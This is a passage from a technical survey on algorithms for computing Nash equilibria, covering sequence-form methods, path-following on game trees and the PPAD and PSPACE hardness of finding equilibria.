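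Koller and Megiddo also used this result to repair Wilson's method. For each leaf, their version tracks the probability that a player's own moves allow play to reach it. When the stored mixture has more strategies than it needs, the program shifts probability among them, without changing any of these leaf probabilities, until one strategy's probability reaches zero. It then discards that strategy. This keeps the size of the stored system comparable to that of the tree.

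Even a small support is hard to find without a path to follow. Testing every support in 13-card poker would mean checking 2⁸¹⁹² sets of strategies for each player. Limiting supports to 14 strategies still leaves about 7 × 10⁴³ sets of that size. Koller and Megiddo's algorithm for finding all equilibria of a two-player tree game relies on small supports and takes exponential time. Wilson's method avoids this search, but the limit on support size does not similarly limit the number of pivots. Each pivot also requires separate searches of the tree to find the missing pure strategies. The sequence form makes these searches unnecessary by describing play through the players' own sequences of moves.

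## Following a path on the tree itself

The sequence form assigns one number to each sequence of moves a player can make, instead of one to each combination of moves at all the player's information sets. I. V. Romanovskii published the idea in 1962, and von Stengel gave it its present compact form in 1996.

### Sequences and realization plans

A sequence is the list of moves that one player makes on the way from the root to some point in the tree. It is empty if the player has not moved yet. With perfect recall, only one series of a player's own moves leads to each of that player's information sets, so every move there ends exactly one sequence. A player therefore has as many sequences as moves, plus the empty one. In 13-card poker, each player has 2 × 13 + 1 = 27 sequences and 8,192 pure strategies. In Kuhn's version, player 1 may have to answer a bet after passing and so has four moves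 per card, which gives 53 sequences and 67,108,864 pure strategies.

A realization plan takes the place of a mixed strategy. It gives each sequence a weight, which is the product of the probabilities with which the player makes the moves in it. The empty sequence has weight 1. At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from there must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. In Kuhn's version, for every card,

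weight(bet) + weight(pass) = 1,

weight(pass, fold) + weight(pass, call) = weight(pass).

These constraints are linear, and there is one for each information set. Dividing the weight of a sequence by the weight of the one before it gives the probability of the last move. If the earlier weight is zero, the ratio is undefined, but in that case the player's own moves keep play from reaching that information set.

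The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the players' weights for their own sequences and the chance probabilities on the path to it. With two players, the payoffs therefore fit into a table with one row per sequence of player 1 and one column per sequence of player 2, and each player's expected payoff is linear in that player's weights. For 13-card poker, this table has 27 × 27 = 729 cells. The 468 leaves fill only 325 of them, and the rest are zero.

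Hou uses a small example from von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman. Player 1 first chooses L or R. After L, player 2 chooses between a and b. After R, player 1 chooses S or T. T leads to player 2's other decision, between d and f. After S, chance sends play to either of player 2's decisions with equal probability. Player 2 knows which decision it is but not how play got there. The payoffs below include the chance probabilities, and empty cells mark combinations that lead to no leaf.

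| | a | b | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 11, 3 | 3, 0 | | |
| **R, S** | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 2 | 12, 0 |
| **R, T** | | | 6, 0 | 0, 1 |

The rows and columns of this table are not complete strategies. Against S, player 2's payoff is the sum of one payoff from the choice between a and b and another from the choice between d and f.

### A small complementarity problem

Let L, S, T, a, b, d and f also stand for the weights of the sequences that end in these moves. Each information set has a value, the most its player can earn from there on. Let v be the value of player 1's first decision and w the value of the second. If r denotes the shortfall of a move, player 1's conditions are

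v = 11a + 3b + r_L and v = w + r_R at the first decision,

w = 12f + r_S and w = 6d + r_T at the second.

As in the normal form, no weight or shortfall is negative, and for each move at least one of the two is zero. The equation v = w + r_R means that R is worth as much as the best continuation after it. The equations thus contain the backward search for a best response that Wilson's method must repeat at every pivot. Player 2's conditions have the same form, comparing 3L with 5S at one decision and 2S with T at the other.

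Hou lists three kinds of equilibrium for this game:

- Player 1 plays L, and player 2 plays a and gives d a probability of at least 1/12. The payoffs are 11 and 3.
- Player 1 plays S with weight 1/3 and T with weight 2/3, and player 2 plays b, with d at 2/3. The payoffs are 4 and 7/3.
- Player 1 mixes L, S and T with weights 5/14, 3/14 and 3/7, while player 2 plays a with probability 1/8 and d with probability 2/3. The payoffs are 4 and 3/2.

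In the second equilibrium v and w are both 4, and L has a shortfall of 1.

For 13-card poker, the complete system has 78 equations, one for each of the 52 moves and one for each of the 26 information sets. A pivot takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with 67 million on the full table. With 52 cards, a pivot on the smaller system takes about 65,000.

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed in 1996 that Lemke's algorithm solves this system. The Lemke–Howson algorithm does not carry over directly, because its rescaling removes only one unknown payoff per player, and here every information set has its own value. Lemke's algorithm uses one extra variable and needs no such rescaling. On some linear complementarity problems, Lemke's algorithm follows an infinite ray without finding a solution. Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel proved that this cannot happen here if one first subtracts a constant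 from the leaf payoffs so that none is positive.

Koller and Pfeffer built the sequence form into Gala, a system that generates a game tree from a short description of the rules and then solves it. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* cites their experiments as evidence that the approach is efficient in practice. But two-player poker is easier than the general case. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the complementarity problem reduces to a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time without following a path. Path-following is needed when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, as in the game with L and R.

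### Starting from any plan

Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman chose the coefficients of Lemke's extra variable so that it equals the weight 1 − t that both players must still put on their starting plans, as in van den Elzen and Talman's method for payoff tables. This also works on game trees because the constraints on realization plans are linear, so a weighted average of two realization plans is again a realization plan.

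Suppose player 1 starts with weight 1/3 on each of L, S and T, and player 2 starts with a = 1/10, b = 9/10 and d = f = 1/2. Against these plans, S earns player 1 the most (6, compared with 3.8 for L and 3 for T), and player 2 prefers b and d. Free weight therefore goes to S, b and d.

As t rises, d becomes more likely, so S earns 6 − 6t and T earns 3 + 3t. Both earn 4 at t = 1/3. With t fixed there, player 1 moves free weight from S to T until S = 7/27 and T = 14/27, which makes d and f equally good for player 2. Then t rises again, while player 2 keeps the probability of d at 2/3, player 1 keeps T twice as likely as S, and the probability of L shrinks in proportion to 1 − t. At t = 1 the players reach the second equilibrium on the list. If player 2 starts with a = b = 1/2 instead, the path ends where player 1 plays L and player 2 plays a and d, which is the best equilibrium for both players.

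As on payoff tables, the path ends at a normal-form perfect equilibrium if every sequence has positive weight at the start. In the missile-crisis game, this excludes the equilibria in which the United States does nothing for fear of nuclear war. If every move starts at probability 1/2, the United States must respond with probability at least (1 − t)/2. For every t below 1, the Soviet Union therefore loses by choosing war, so it puts its free weight on compromise and chooses war with probability (1 − t)/2. This probability falls to 1/501 at t = 499/501. At that point, responding becomes as good for the United States as doing nothing, the United States moves its free weight to responding, and the path ends with the United States responding and the Soviet Union compromising.

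Hou, Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria*, note that this procedure is equivalent to Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure in sequence form, and extend it to any number of players. In their version, each player responds to an average of the others' current plans and a prior plan. With three or more players the path is curved, so they follow it with a smooth method instead of pivoting.

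### A structure theorem for trees

The global Newton method for payoff tables depends on Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem that the equilibrium graph has no branches. A tree has far fewer payoffs than its table, so the theorem does not automatically apply to trees. *Structure theorems for game trees* (Govindan and Wilson, 2002) contains a counterexample to a natural version for trees, which replaces strategies with outcomes, meaning probability distributions over the leaves. This version is natural because many equilibria of a tree differ only in moves that nobody ever makes.

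The missile-crisis game shows how a branch can arise. Let s be the Soviet Union's payoff from war minus its payoff from compromise. In the original game, s = −1001.

- When s is negative, there are two equilibrium outcomes. Either the United States responds and the Soviet Union compromises, or the United States does nothing.
- When s is positive, the Soviet Union would choose war, so the only outcome is that the United States does nothing.
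- When s = 0, the Soviet Union is willing to mix, and a continuous range of outcomes connects the two.

The outcome "do nothing" exists for every s, and the connecting range joins it at s = 0. Three branches of the graph meet at that point, so a program that arrives along one of them can continue along either of the other two.

Govindan and Wilson repair the theorem by requiring every path through the tree to have a small positive probability. If the United States must respond at least occasionally, the Soviet Union has to choose well at its own decision, so "do nothing" is no longer an equilibrium outcome for negative s, which leaves one unbranched curve. They also show that, without the requirement, the graph is still the closure of finitely many pieces, each a smooth copy of a connected region of the payoff space.

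### The global Newton method on sequences

Blum and colleagues describe the algorithm that follows from this theorem. It keeps the equation w = R(w) + V(R(w)) + λb from the normal-form method, but its entries now correspond to terminal sequences, those with which a player can arrive at a leaf. Three of its parts change:

- **The bonuses.** Each terminal sequence h has a bonus. To find the starting equilibrium, a program works backwards from the leaves and at each information set picks the move that leads to the largest bonus.
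- **The payoffs.** Vₕ is the sum, over all leaves consistent with h, of the payoff times the other players' weights and the chance probabilities. It is only one part of the player's payoff, because a player cannot follow one sequence and ignore decisions that arise after other moves by the opponents.
- **The projection.** R maps w to the nearest realization plan. For a payoff table this takes one subtraction per player, but here the program has to solve a small quadratic program.

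The Jacobian entry for a sequence h of one player and a sequence h′ of another is a sum over the leaves consistent with both. In the three-player poker game with 8,580 leaves, filling the whole matrix takes at most 6 × 8,580 = 51,480 terms. The same calculation on the payoff table takes about 3.3 × 10¹² terms.

Blum and colleagues required every weight to be at least 0.0001. Without this floor, players could behave arbitrarily at information sets that play never reaches, and the resulting continuum of solutions could make the path branch. The result is an ε-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another plan that respects the floor. This differs from an epsilon-equilibrium, in which a player may still gain a small amount by deviating. As the floor goes to zero, the ε-perfect equilibria approach a perfect equilibrium of the original game. A smaller floor does not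 increase the running time, though machine precision limits how small it can be.

### Influence diagrams

A tree can itself be exponentially large when many players move. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams in 2001 to describe such games compactly. A diagram has one node for each chance event, each decision and each component of a player's payoff. Arrows into a decision show what the player knows when making it, and arrows into a payoff show what that payoff depends on.

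In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, each landowner along a road first plans either a store or a house, then builds one or the other. Between the two stages, each landowner except the first sees a noisy report of what the neighbour has planned. Landowners who depart from their plans incur a penalty. With nine landowners there are 18 decisions and eight reports, so the tree has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, leaves. But when building, a landowner knows only their own plan and at most one report, so each has at most eight terminal sequences, and all nine together have 68.

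The path therefore lies in a small space, and the remaining difficulty is calculating the Jacobian without summing over 67 million leaves. Once every player has a strategy, the diagram becomes a Bayesian network, a graph that splits a joint probability distribution into one conditional distribution per variable. Each entry of the Jacobian is an expected value in this network. To calculate the entries for two players, a program needs only the joint distribution of their decisions, the information they have when deciding, and the variables that affect the payoff.

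A standard algorithm provides these distributions. It groups the variables into overlapping sets called cliques, arranges the cliques in a tree, and passes tables of probabilities between neighbouring cliques. If there are ℓ cliques, n players and u payoff nodes, and the table of the largest clique has d entries, the Jacobian takes time of the order of

ℓ²d³ + und⁴.

The number d is exponential in the width, which is the number of variables in the largest clique, but not in the number of variables in the game. In the three-player road game each clique has four yes-or-no variables, so d = 16. Adding landowners lengthens the chain of cliques without enlarging them. The time to compute the Jacobian then grows with the square of the number of players, and the time for the linear algebra in each step grows with the cube. If each player's payoff depended on everyone's decisions, all the decisions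 would belong to one clique and most of the saving would disappear.

Blum and colleagues tested the method on road games with 2 to 9 players and on chain games with 2 to 21 players, in which decisions with three options alternate with chance events. They ran each size 20 times with different random bonuses, and compared the method with Gambit and with the version that adds up the leaves of the tree. The leaf-by-leaf version was faster than Gambit, but neither could handle the larger games within the time and the 2 GB of memory available. The diagram version solved all sizes, and its time per step closely followed a cubic curve. The comparison leaves out the time needed to convert the diagrams into trees. Including it would have widened the gap.

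The paths were less predictable. Only two chain games, both with seven players, needed a restart from a new bonus vector. Road games with eight players needed 1.2 restarts on average, whereas with nine players all but two runs succeeded at the first attempt. When Blum and colleagues switched off the adaptive step size, the average number of steps on games with random payoffs grew roughly in proportion to the number of players, though they have no theorem that explains this.

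### The logit path on a tree

McKelvey and Palfrey extended quantal response equilibrium to trees in 1998. In their version, a player makes mistakes at each information set separately instead of choosing a complete strategy with one random error. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(λu), where u is the move's expected payoff once play reaches the information set, given that everyone, including the same player later on, makes mistakes at the same precision λ. Every move has positive probability at any finite λ, so play can reach every information set and u is always defined.

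As λ grows, the path approaches a sequential equilibrium, in which every move is optimal given the player's beliefs about which node of the information set they are at, even at information sets that the players never reach. The logit path on the payoff table does not have this property. Suppose the United States earns 3 instead of 0 by doing nothing in the missile-crisis game. Doing nothing is then always better than responding, so the Soviet Union never gets to move in equilibrium.

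In the payoff table, the gap between the Soviet Union's two payoffs is 1001 times the probability of a response. That probability shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ), so λ times the gap goes to zero and the path ends with the Soviet Union equally likely to choose war or compromise. On the tree, the Soviet Union compares −1000 for war with 1 for compromise at its own decision, however unlikely that decision is to be reached. It chooses war with probability 1/(1 + exp(1001λ)), which is about 0.00004 at λ = 0.01.

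Turocy showed in 2010 how to trace the tree version numerically, and Gambit's logit program traces this version by default when the input is a tree. The unknowns are the logarithms of the move probabilities. In 13-card poker there are 52 of them, compared with 16,384 when the unknowns are for strategies. Like the normal-form path, this one depends on how the modeller describes the game. In a choice among three options, each option starts with probability 1/3. If the modeller splits the choice into two successive ones, the starting probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the path may lead to a different equilibrium.

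### Barrier paths on sequences

Recent smooth methods for any number of players combine sequences with the logarithmic barrier. In Hou's version, player i chooses weights to maximize

(1 − t)·(expected payoff) + t·Σ (gₕ ln xₕ − xₕ),

where xₕ is the weight of sequence h, gₕ is its weight in a starting plan, and the sum covers the sequences after which the player has no further move. At t = 1 the opponents have no influence, and the only solution is the starting plan, which can be any plan with positive weights. At t = 0 the game is the original one. In between, the barrier keeps all weights positive.

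For each of these last sequences, the optimality conditions give weight × shortfall = t·gₕ. Hou uses this to replace the two unknowns by a single number z, with

weight = ((z + √(z² + 4c))/2)^κ and shortfall = ((−z + √(z² + 4c))/2)^κ,

where κ is greater than 2 and c is the κ-th root of t·gₕ. The product of the two is then always t·gₕ. At t = 0 the formulas become max(0, z)^κ and max(0, −z)^κ, which for κ = 2 would be Herings and Peeters's change of variables.

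The convergence proof combines Browder's theorem with a small random vector, as the proof for payoff tables does. Hou multiplies the vector by t(1 − t), which leaves both ends of the path unchanged. The convergence result holds for every finite tree with perfect recall, including trees with exact payoff ties, and every limit of the path as t goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium. A second version applies the barrier to the probabilities of moves instead of the weights of whole sequences.

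Hou tested both versions on random trees in which three players move in turn and nobody sees the move immediately before their own. Payoffs were integers from −10 to 10, and there were 20 games of each size. The table gives medians, with times relative to the smallest tree. Where the two versions' medians differ, they are shown as a range.

| Moves deep × options | Leaves | Unknowns | Steps | Time | Failures out of 20 |
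|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 2 | 32 | 49 | 157 | 1 | none |
| 6 × 2 | 64 | 97 | 166–178 | 4 | none |
| 7 × 2 | 128 | 193 | 197–240 | 23–30 | none |
| 8 × 2 | 256 | 385 | 227–279 | 190–202 | 5 and 3 |
| 4 × 5 | 625 | 193 | 234–239 | 136–144 | 2 and 4 |

Between the smallest tree and the one with 256 leaves, the number of steps rose by less than 80% while the time rose about 200-fold, so almost all the additional time came from each step taking longer. The trees with 128 and 625 leaves have the same number of unknowns and needed similar numbers of steps, but the 625-leaf tree took roughly five times as long. This is probably because, with three players, each step has to recalculate payoffs and derivatives from all the leaves.

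Even so, these games are far too large for any method that writes out the payoff table. The tree with 256 leaves has 128 information sets with two moves each, so its table would have 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, cells.

A run counted as a failure if it exceeded a limit on steps or time, so the failed runs may have been following long paths rather than losing track of them. The successful runs were not very precise. Hou stopped at t = 0.0001, where the correction tolerance was still about 0.03, whereas Blum and colleagues reached errors of 10⁻¹² on their diagrams.

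No run failed on a second type of tree, which had four players and was up to 40 moves deep. The median number of steps was 106 or 107 at depth 10 and 113 to 119 at depth 40. These trees are long and narrow, and the number of unknowns grows only in proportion to their depth. Hou compared the two versions only with each other, so the tests do not show whether a barrier path is faster than the global Newton method on the same trees.

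Hou and colleagues' 2025 path to normal-form perfect equilibria combines a barrier with a floor under the weights, and the barrier vanishes much faster than the floor. At t = 0.1, the floor is at 13% of its initial size and the barrier is at 0.15%. At t = 0.05, the floor is at 7% and the barrier is at less than a millionth.

Their path runs from t = 2 to t = 0. At t = 2, the weights at each information set have a fixed sum, whatever the player does elsewhere. Between t = 2 and t = 1, the constraints gradually link the information sets until the weights form a realization plan. Between t = 1 and t = 0, the original game replaces the barrier.

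Proper equilibria are harder to describe with sequences, because their definition ranks all of a player's pure strategies by payoff, and there are exponentially many. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* instead ranks sequences by the highest payoff that a player can get while committed to following each one. In the game with L and R, at the second equilibrium, committing to L gives 3, and committing to R, to R and S, or to R and T gives 4. Minimum weights on groups of sequences then make mistakes that lose more payoff less likely.

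### Cheaper steps, but not fewer

In sequence form, a smooth path for 13-card poker has 79 unknowns: one for each move, one for each information set, and t. Solving the linear equations at one step takes about 490,000 operations, up to a constant factor. At 100 billion operations per second, that is about five microseconds, compared with 44 seconds on the payoff table. With 52 cards there are 313 unknowns, and a step takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

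No comparable result limits the number of steps. Any two-player payoff table can be written as a tree in which each player moves once without seeing the other's choice. In this tree, each nonempty sequence is a single pure strategy, and the constraints only require the weights to sum to one. With a bonus on one strategy, the global Newton method on this tree takes the same steps as Lemke–Howson on the table. It therefore needs exponentially many steps on Savani's games, whichever strategy receives the bonus.

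## How long the path can be

Savani's exponentially long paths are specific to the Lemke–Howson algorithm. Another method might find an equilibrium of the same games quickly, and it might be possible to compute the end of the path without following every step.

### Games that are slow from every start

Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, construct games on which Lemke–Howson is slow whichever label is missing. In these games, each player's feasible region is a dual cyclic polytope, whose corners follow a simple rule in every dimension.

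Suppose each player has d strategies, where d is even. Each region then has 2d facets, one per label, and every corner lies on d of them. A string of 2d bits can describe a corner, with a 1 for each facet the corner lies on. In a dual cyclic polytope, a string with d ones represents a corner exactly when every run of ones has even length, counting the two ends as adjacent. For d = 4, 01101100 represents a corner and 01101010 does not.

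A pivot changes one 1 to 0 and one 0 to 1. If the path leaves the fourth facet from 01111000, the result is 01101000, where the 1 in position five stands alone. Restoring position four would undo the step, so the pivot must put a 1 in position six, which gives 01101100.

For d = 4, the row player's facets have the labels 1 to 8 in order, and the column player's have the labels 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7. The path starts at the artificial equilibrium, 11110000 for the row player and 00001111 for the column player. The only equilibrium is the same pair with the strings exchanged, where both players use all their strategies. With label 1 missing, the path reaches this equilibrium after 20 pivots.

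Savani and von Stengel prove that this path consists of several copies of the paths for d − 2, extended by a few fixed bits. It visits 5 pairs of corners for d = 2, 21 for d = 4 and 89 for d = 6, which is every third Fibonacci number. Each increase of d by 2 thus multiplies the length by about 4.24. Other missing labels give a path made of two shorter ones, from games whose sizes add up to about d. The best choice splits d roughly in half, so its length grows like the square root of the longest. Their formulas give these numbers of pivots:

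| Strategies per player | Best missing label | Worst missing label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 6 | 16 | 88 |
| 20 | 3,192 | 2,178,308 |
| 40 | 4,356,616 | 4.1 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10³¹ |

The path length grows like 1.43ᵈ from the best start and 2.06ᵈ from the worst, where d is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies and a million pivots per second, following the path from the best start would take about 350 years.

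Walter Morris had found exponentially long paths in 1994 for a version of the algorithm that finds only symmetric equilibria of symmetric games. The ordinary algorithm solves those games in two or three steps, because they also have pure equilibria that are not symmetric. Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky later turned Morris's examples into hard cases for the ordinary algorithm. In their "imitation games", the column player earns 1 for matching the row player's choice and 0 otherwise. The length of the shortest paths in these games grows like 1.25ᵈ, and that of the longest like 1.55ᵈ.

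### A long path in an easy game

A different method easily solves all these hard square games. Each game's only equilibrium uses every strategy, so a program that tests the full supports first finds it immediately by solving linear equations.

Savani and von Stengel therefore add columns until the column player has 2d strategies. In every equilibrium of the larger game, the row player uses all d rows and the column player uses d columns, but only a fraction of about 1.44 × 0.6ᵈ of the possible sets of d columns can occur in an equilibrium. After a random shuffle of the columns, a wrong guess doesn't help find a right one, so support enumeration needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ guesses on average, or about 17,000 for d = 20. Shuffling doesn't change the Lemke–Howson paths, which are about as long as in the square games.

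These games are hard for two algorithms, but someone who knows how they were built can solve them in 2d + 1 specially chosen pivots. Savani and von Stengel also ask whether Lemke's more general algorithm would solve them quickly on average from a random starting point.

In 1989, Michael Hirsch, Christos Papadimitriou and Stephen Vavasis proved a lower bound for simplicial search and every other algorithm that looks for a fixed point of a function only by evaluating the function at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of evaluations is exponential in both the number of variables and the number of digits of accuracy. The fixed point can lie at the end of a long winding tunnel of grid cells, and the function's values outside the tunnel don't indicate where it leads.

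A program that has the payoff table knows more than function values at isolated points, so this bound doesn't cover all algorithms for games.

### How hard it is to find any equilibrium

In 1994, Papadimitriou defined PPAD, a class of search problems, to compare the difficulty of problems regardless of the algorithm. The class formalizes the door-in, door-out argument. Each of 2ⁿ rooms has an n-bit number. A small circuit S computes the number of the next room, and another, P, computes the number of the previous room. A door leads from room v to room w only if S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so every room has at most one way in and one way out. Room 00…0 has a way out but no way in.

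The End of the Line problem is to find any other room with exactly one door. Such a room must exist, by the same argument as before, and anyone can check a proposed answer by running the circuits a few times. PPAD contains every search problem that a program can translate into End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and every other problem in PPAD translates into it in the same way.

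PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument, directed version". "Directed" means that the program can compute from its current room alone which neighbour comes next. For Lemke–Howson, the sign of the determinant behind Shapley's index gives this direction. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore in PPAD. According to Daskalakis, Lemke–Howson inspired the arguments that led to the definition of PPAD.

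Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse for games with three or more players, showing that any End of the Line problem can be translated into a game whose approximate equilibria give a solution to the problem. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved it for two players.

1. It draws the line of rooms as a tube inside a three-dimensional cube, and defines a function on the cube whose fixed points lie only at the ends of tubes. The starting point of the line is the one end that is not a fixed point.
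2. It writes this function as a circuit of simple arithmetic operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying by a constant.
3. It builds a game with many players in which the probability that a player chooses strategy 1 represents a number in the circuit. Small groups of players carry out the operations.
4. It combines all these players into two.

The operation that halves a number illustrates the third stage. Suppose player v should play strategy 1 with half the probability that player u does. A third player, w, chooses between A and B. Player w earns 1/2 from A when u plays strategy 1, and 1 from B when v plays strategy 1. Player v earns 1 for playing strategy 1 when w plays A, or strategy 0 when w plays B, and nothing otherwise.

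In equilibrium, v's probability of playing 1 is exactly half of u's. If it were more than half, w would choose B and v would then always play 0. If it were less than half, w would choose A and v would then always play 1. Both cases contradict their assumptions.

In the last stage, each small player becomes two pure strategies of one of the two large players. The payoffs make the large players give each pair a reasonable share of probability, and the split within the pair represents the small player's mixed strategy.

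Some restrictions do not make the problem easier. Daskalakis lists "win-lose" games, in which every payoff is 0 or 1, as PPAD-complete too.

All these results show that a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibrium would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time. They don't rule out such an algorithm. A proof that none exists would also prove P ≠ NP, because a solution to End of the Line is easy to check. P versus NP was unsolved as of November 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

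### Approximate equilibria and random noise

Approximate equilibria are also hard to compute. The original translation proves this only for exponentially small errors, because its three-dimensional tube needs an exponentially fine grid. In 2006, Chen, Deng and Shang-Hua Teng folded the line into a cube with many dimensions, where a coarse grid already has exponentially many cells. This extended the result to errors as large as one over a polynomial in the size of the game. Unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm, no method can find an ε-equilibrium of every two-player game in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

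This also means that small random changes to the payoffs do not make equilibria easy to compute in general. If every payoff changes by at most σ, an equilibrium of the changed game is an ε-equilibrium of the original, with ε at most 2σ. An algorithm that was fast on average for slightly randomized games would therefore quickly find approximate equilibria of the original games. Chen, Deng and Teng conclude that no algorithm, including Lemke–Howson, can be fast in this sense unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. Their result covers noise that is inversely polynomial in the size of the game, so it does not exclude fast algorithms under much larger noise.

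Coarse approximations of equilibria in two-player games are much easier to compute. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Daskalakis describes an algorithm that picks any row i, finds the best column j against it, and then finds the best row k against j. The row player plays i and k with probability 1/2 each, and the column player plays j. Each player uses a best response at least half of the time, so neither can gain more than 1/2 by deviating. In the running game, starting from Top gives Right and then Bottom. The row player earns 2.5 on average and could earn 4 by always playing Bottom, a gain of half the range of that player's payoffs.

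By 2022, polynomial-time algorithms could find an ε-equilibrium for any fixed ε above 1/3, improving on an earlier guarantee of 1/2. An algorithm that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003 works for any fixed ε > 0 and takes time n^(O(log n/ε²)) in a game with n strategies per player. If about log n/ε² pure strategies are drawn at random from each player's equilibrium strategy and each draw is given equal weight, all payoffs are likely to stay close to their equilibrium values. Some pair of these mixtures must therefore be an ε-equilibrium, and the algorithm tests every possible pair.

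Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant ε, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of every two-player game with n actions per player substantially faster than about n^(log n), assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis for PPAD. This hypothesis holds that solving End of the Line with circuits of size m takes time of about 2ᵐ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

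The older Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, is now known to be false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI found an algorithm that takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor, for formulas with n variables. End of the Line can be written as such a formula with about as many variables as the circuits have gates, so the same speedup applies there. But the algorithm reduces the exponent by less than a logarithmic factor, which the PPAD hypothesis allows, so it does not undermine the basis of Rubinstein's conclusion.

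A related question is whether equilibrium remains hard to find when a small share of the players may have a large incentive to deviate. *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015) expresses this as the conjecture that finding values that approximately satisfy all but a small constant fraction of a circuit's gates is as hard as End of the Line, with only slightly longer instances. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes one titled "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", which describes the kind of result conjectured in 2015.

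### What this means for game trees

Constantinos Daskalakis, Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou showed in 2006 that equilibria of game trees are not much harder to find than equilibria of games given as payoff tables, even though a tree's payoff table can be exponentially larger than the tree. Their theorem covers many kinds of compactly described games in which a short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the expected payoffs. Player groups like those above can carry out this arithmetic, which gives a two-player game of polynomial size. An approximate equilibrium of that game gives an approximate equilibrium of the original.

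The method extends to game trees. The payoff from a move is a sum over leaves of products of move probabilities, so computing it takes a number of operations polynomial in the size of the tree. The resulting two-player game is unrelated to the tree's own normal form. The exponential growth of the payoff table therefore comes from one particular way of converting a tree, but the alternative is too elaborate to be practical.

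Any two-player table can be written as a small tree, so finding an equilibrium is at least as hard for trees as for tables. The problem for trees is also PPAD-complete, with an approximate equilibrium if there are three or more players. Even with the sequence form, neither Lemke's algorithm nor any other can guarantee a polynomial number of steps unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

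### Finding the equilibrium at the end of a given path

A solution of End of the Line can be on any line, even one that doesn't include room 00…0. A path-following method finds a particular solution, the other end of the line that starts at room 00…0. One can check that a proposed room has only one door, but there is no obvious short proof that it lies on that line.

Papadimitriou proved that finding the other end of the line is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes, and it includes every problem in NP. The proof treats a program's run as a line of states. Each step leads from one state to the next, and if the program is reversible, each state has only one predecessor. The end of the line is the result of the computation. Since a computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states, the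 line can be exponentially long.

Goldberg and colleagues transfer this result to games. They begin with the tube in the three-dimensional cube. Outside the tube, the function pushes every point towards the corner where the tube begins. They compare this function with a simpler one that has no tube and only one fixed point, next to the same corner.

As t rises from 0 to 1, the simple function turns into the target. In the background, well outside all tubes, both functions and every function in between move points in the same direction, so none of them can have a fixed point there. By Browder's theorem, a connected set of fixed points leads from the simple function to the target. It starts in the tube at the corner and cannot cross the background to another tube, so the homotopy has to follow the line to the far end of this one.

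In the game version, one player acts as a switch. If this player chooses 0, the others simulate the simple function, and if it chooses 1, they simulate the function with the tube. Goldberg and colleagues convert this into a two-player game in which the switch is a pair of the column player's strategies, with a slight preference for 1. They also give each player an extra strategy that is the obvious choice in the starting game.

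While the row player uses the additional strategy, the column player gets a slightly higher payoff for setting the switch to 0. As t rises, the row player stops using that strategy, so the extra payoff shrinks and the switch moves from 0 to 1. The equilibrium at t = 1 gives the end of the line. Finding the equilibrium selected by this form of the linear tracing procedure is therefore PSPACE-complete, even for two players.

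A starting game may also come from a prior, as Harsanyi intended. For a uniform prior, Goldberg and colleagues give each player one more strategy, which always gives its user a payoff of −10. Nobody plays it in equilibrium, but they can choose its effect on the opponent's payoffs freely, so they make the best responses to uniform play the same as in the previous construction. The result then also covers the equilibria that the methods of Herings and van den Elzen, Herings and Peeters, and van den Elzen and Talman find.

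The proof for Lemke–Howson needs an extra step because the user can drop any label, and each choice might lead to a different equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of the hard game and four additional strategies into a larger game. Whichever strategy receives the bonus, at least one copy does not contain it. The total probability of the four additional strategies, counting both players, is at least 1 at the start and at most 1/25 at the end. Since this total changes continuously, it can act as the fading extra payoff in a copy without the bonus, which then goes through the same sequence as before. Every equilibrium that Lemke–Howson can reach in this game contains the same answer.

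Following the path can take too long, as it does in Savani and von Stengel's games. The PSPACE result implies that no other algorithm can find the path's endpoint in polynomial time, unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved in polynomial time. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) lists the approximate solutions found by Scarf's simplicial algorithm among those that are equally hard to compute.

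### Two-player zero-sum games

If one player's gain is always the other's loss, both questions have an easy answer. The row player looks for the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed payoff v, which is a linear program:

maximize v subject to Σᵢ xᵢaᵢⱼ ≥ v for every column j, Σᵢ xᵢ = 1 and xᵢ ≥ 0,

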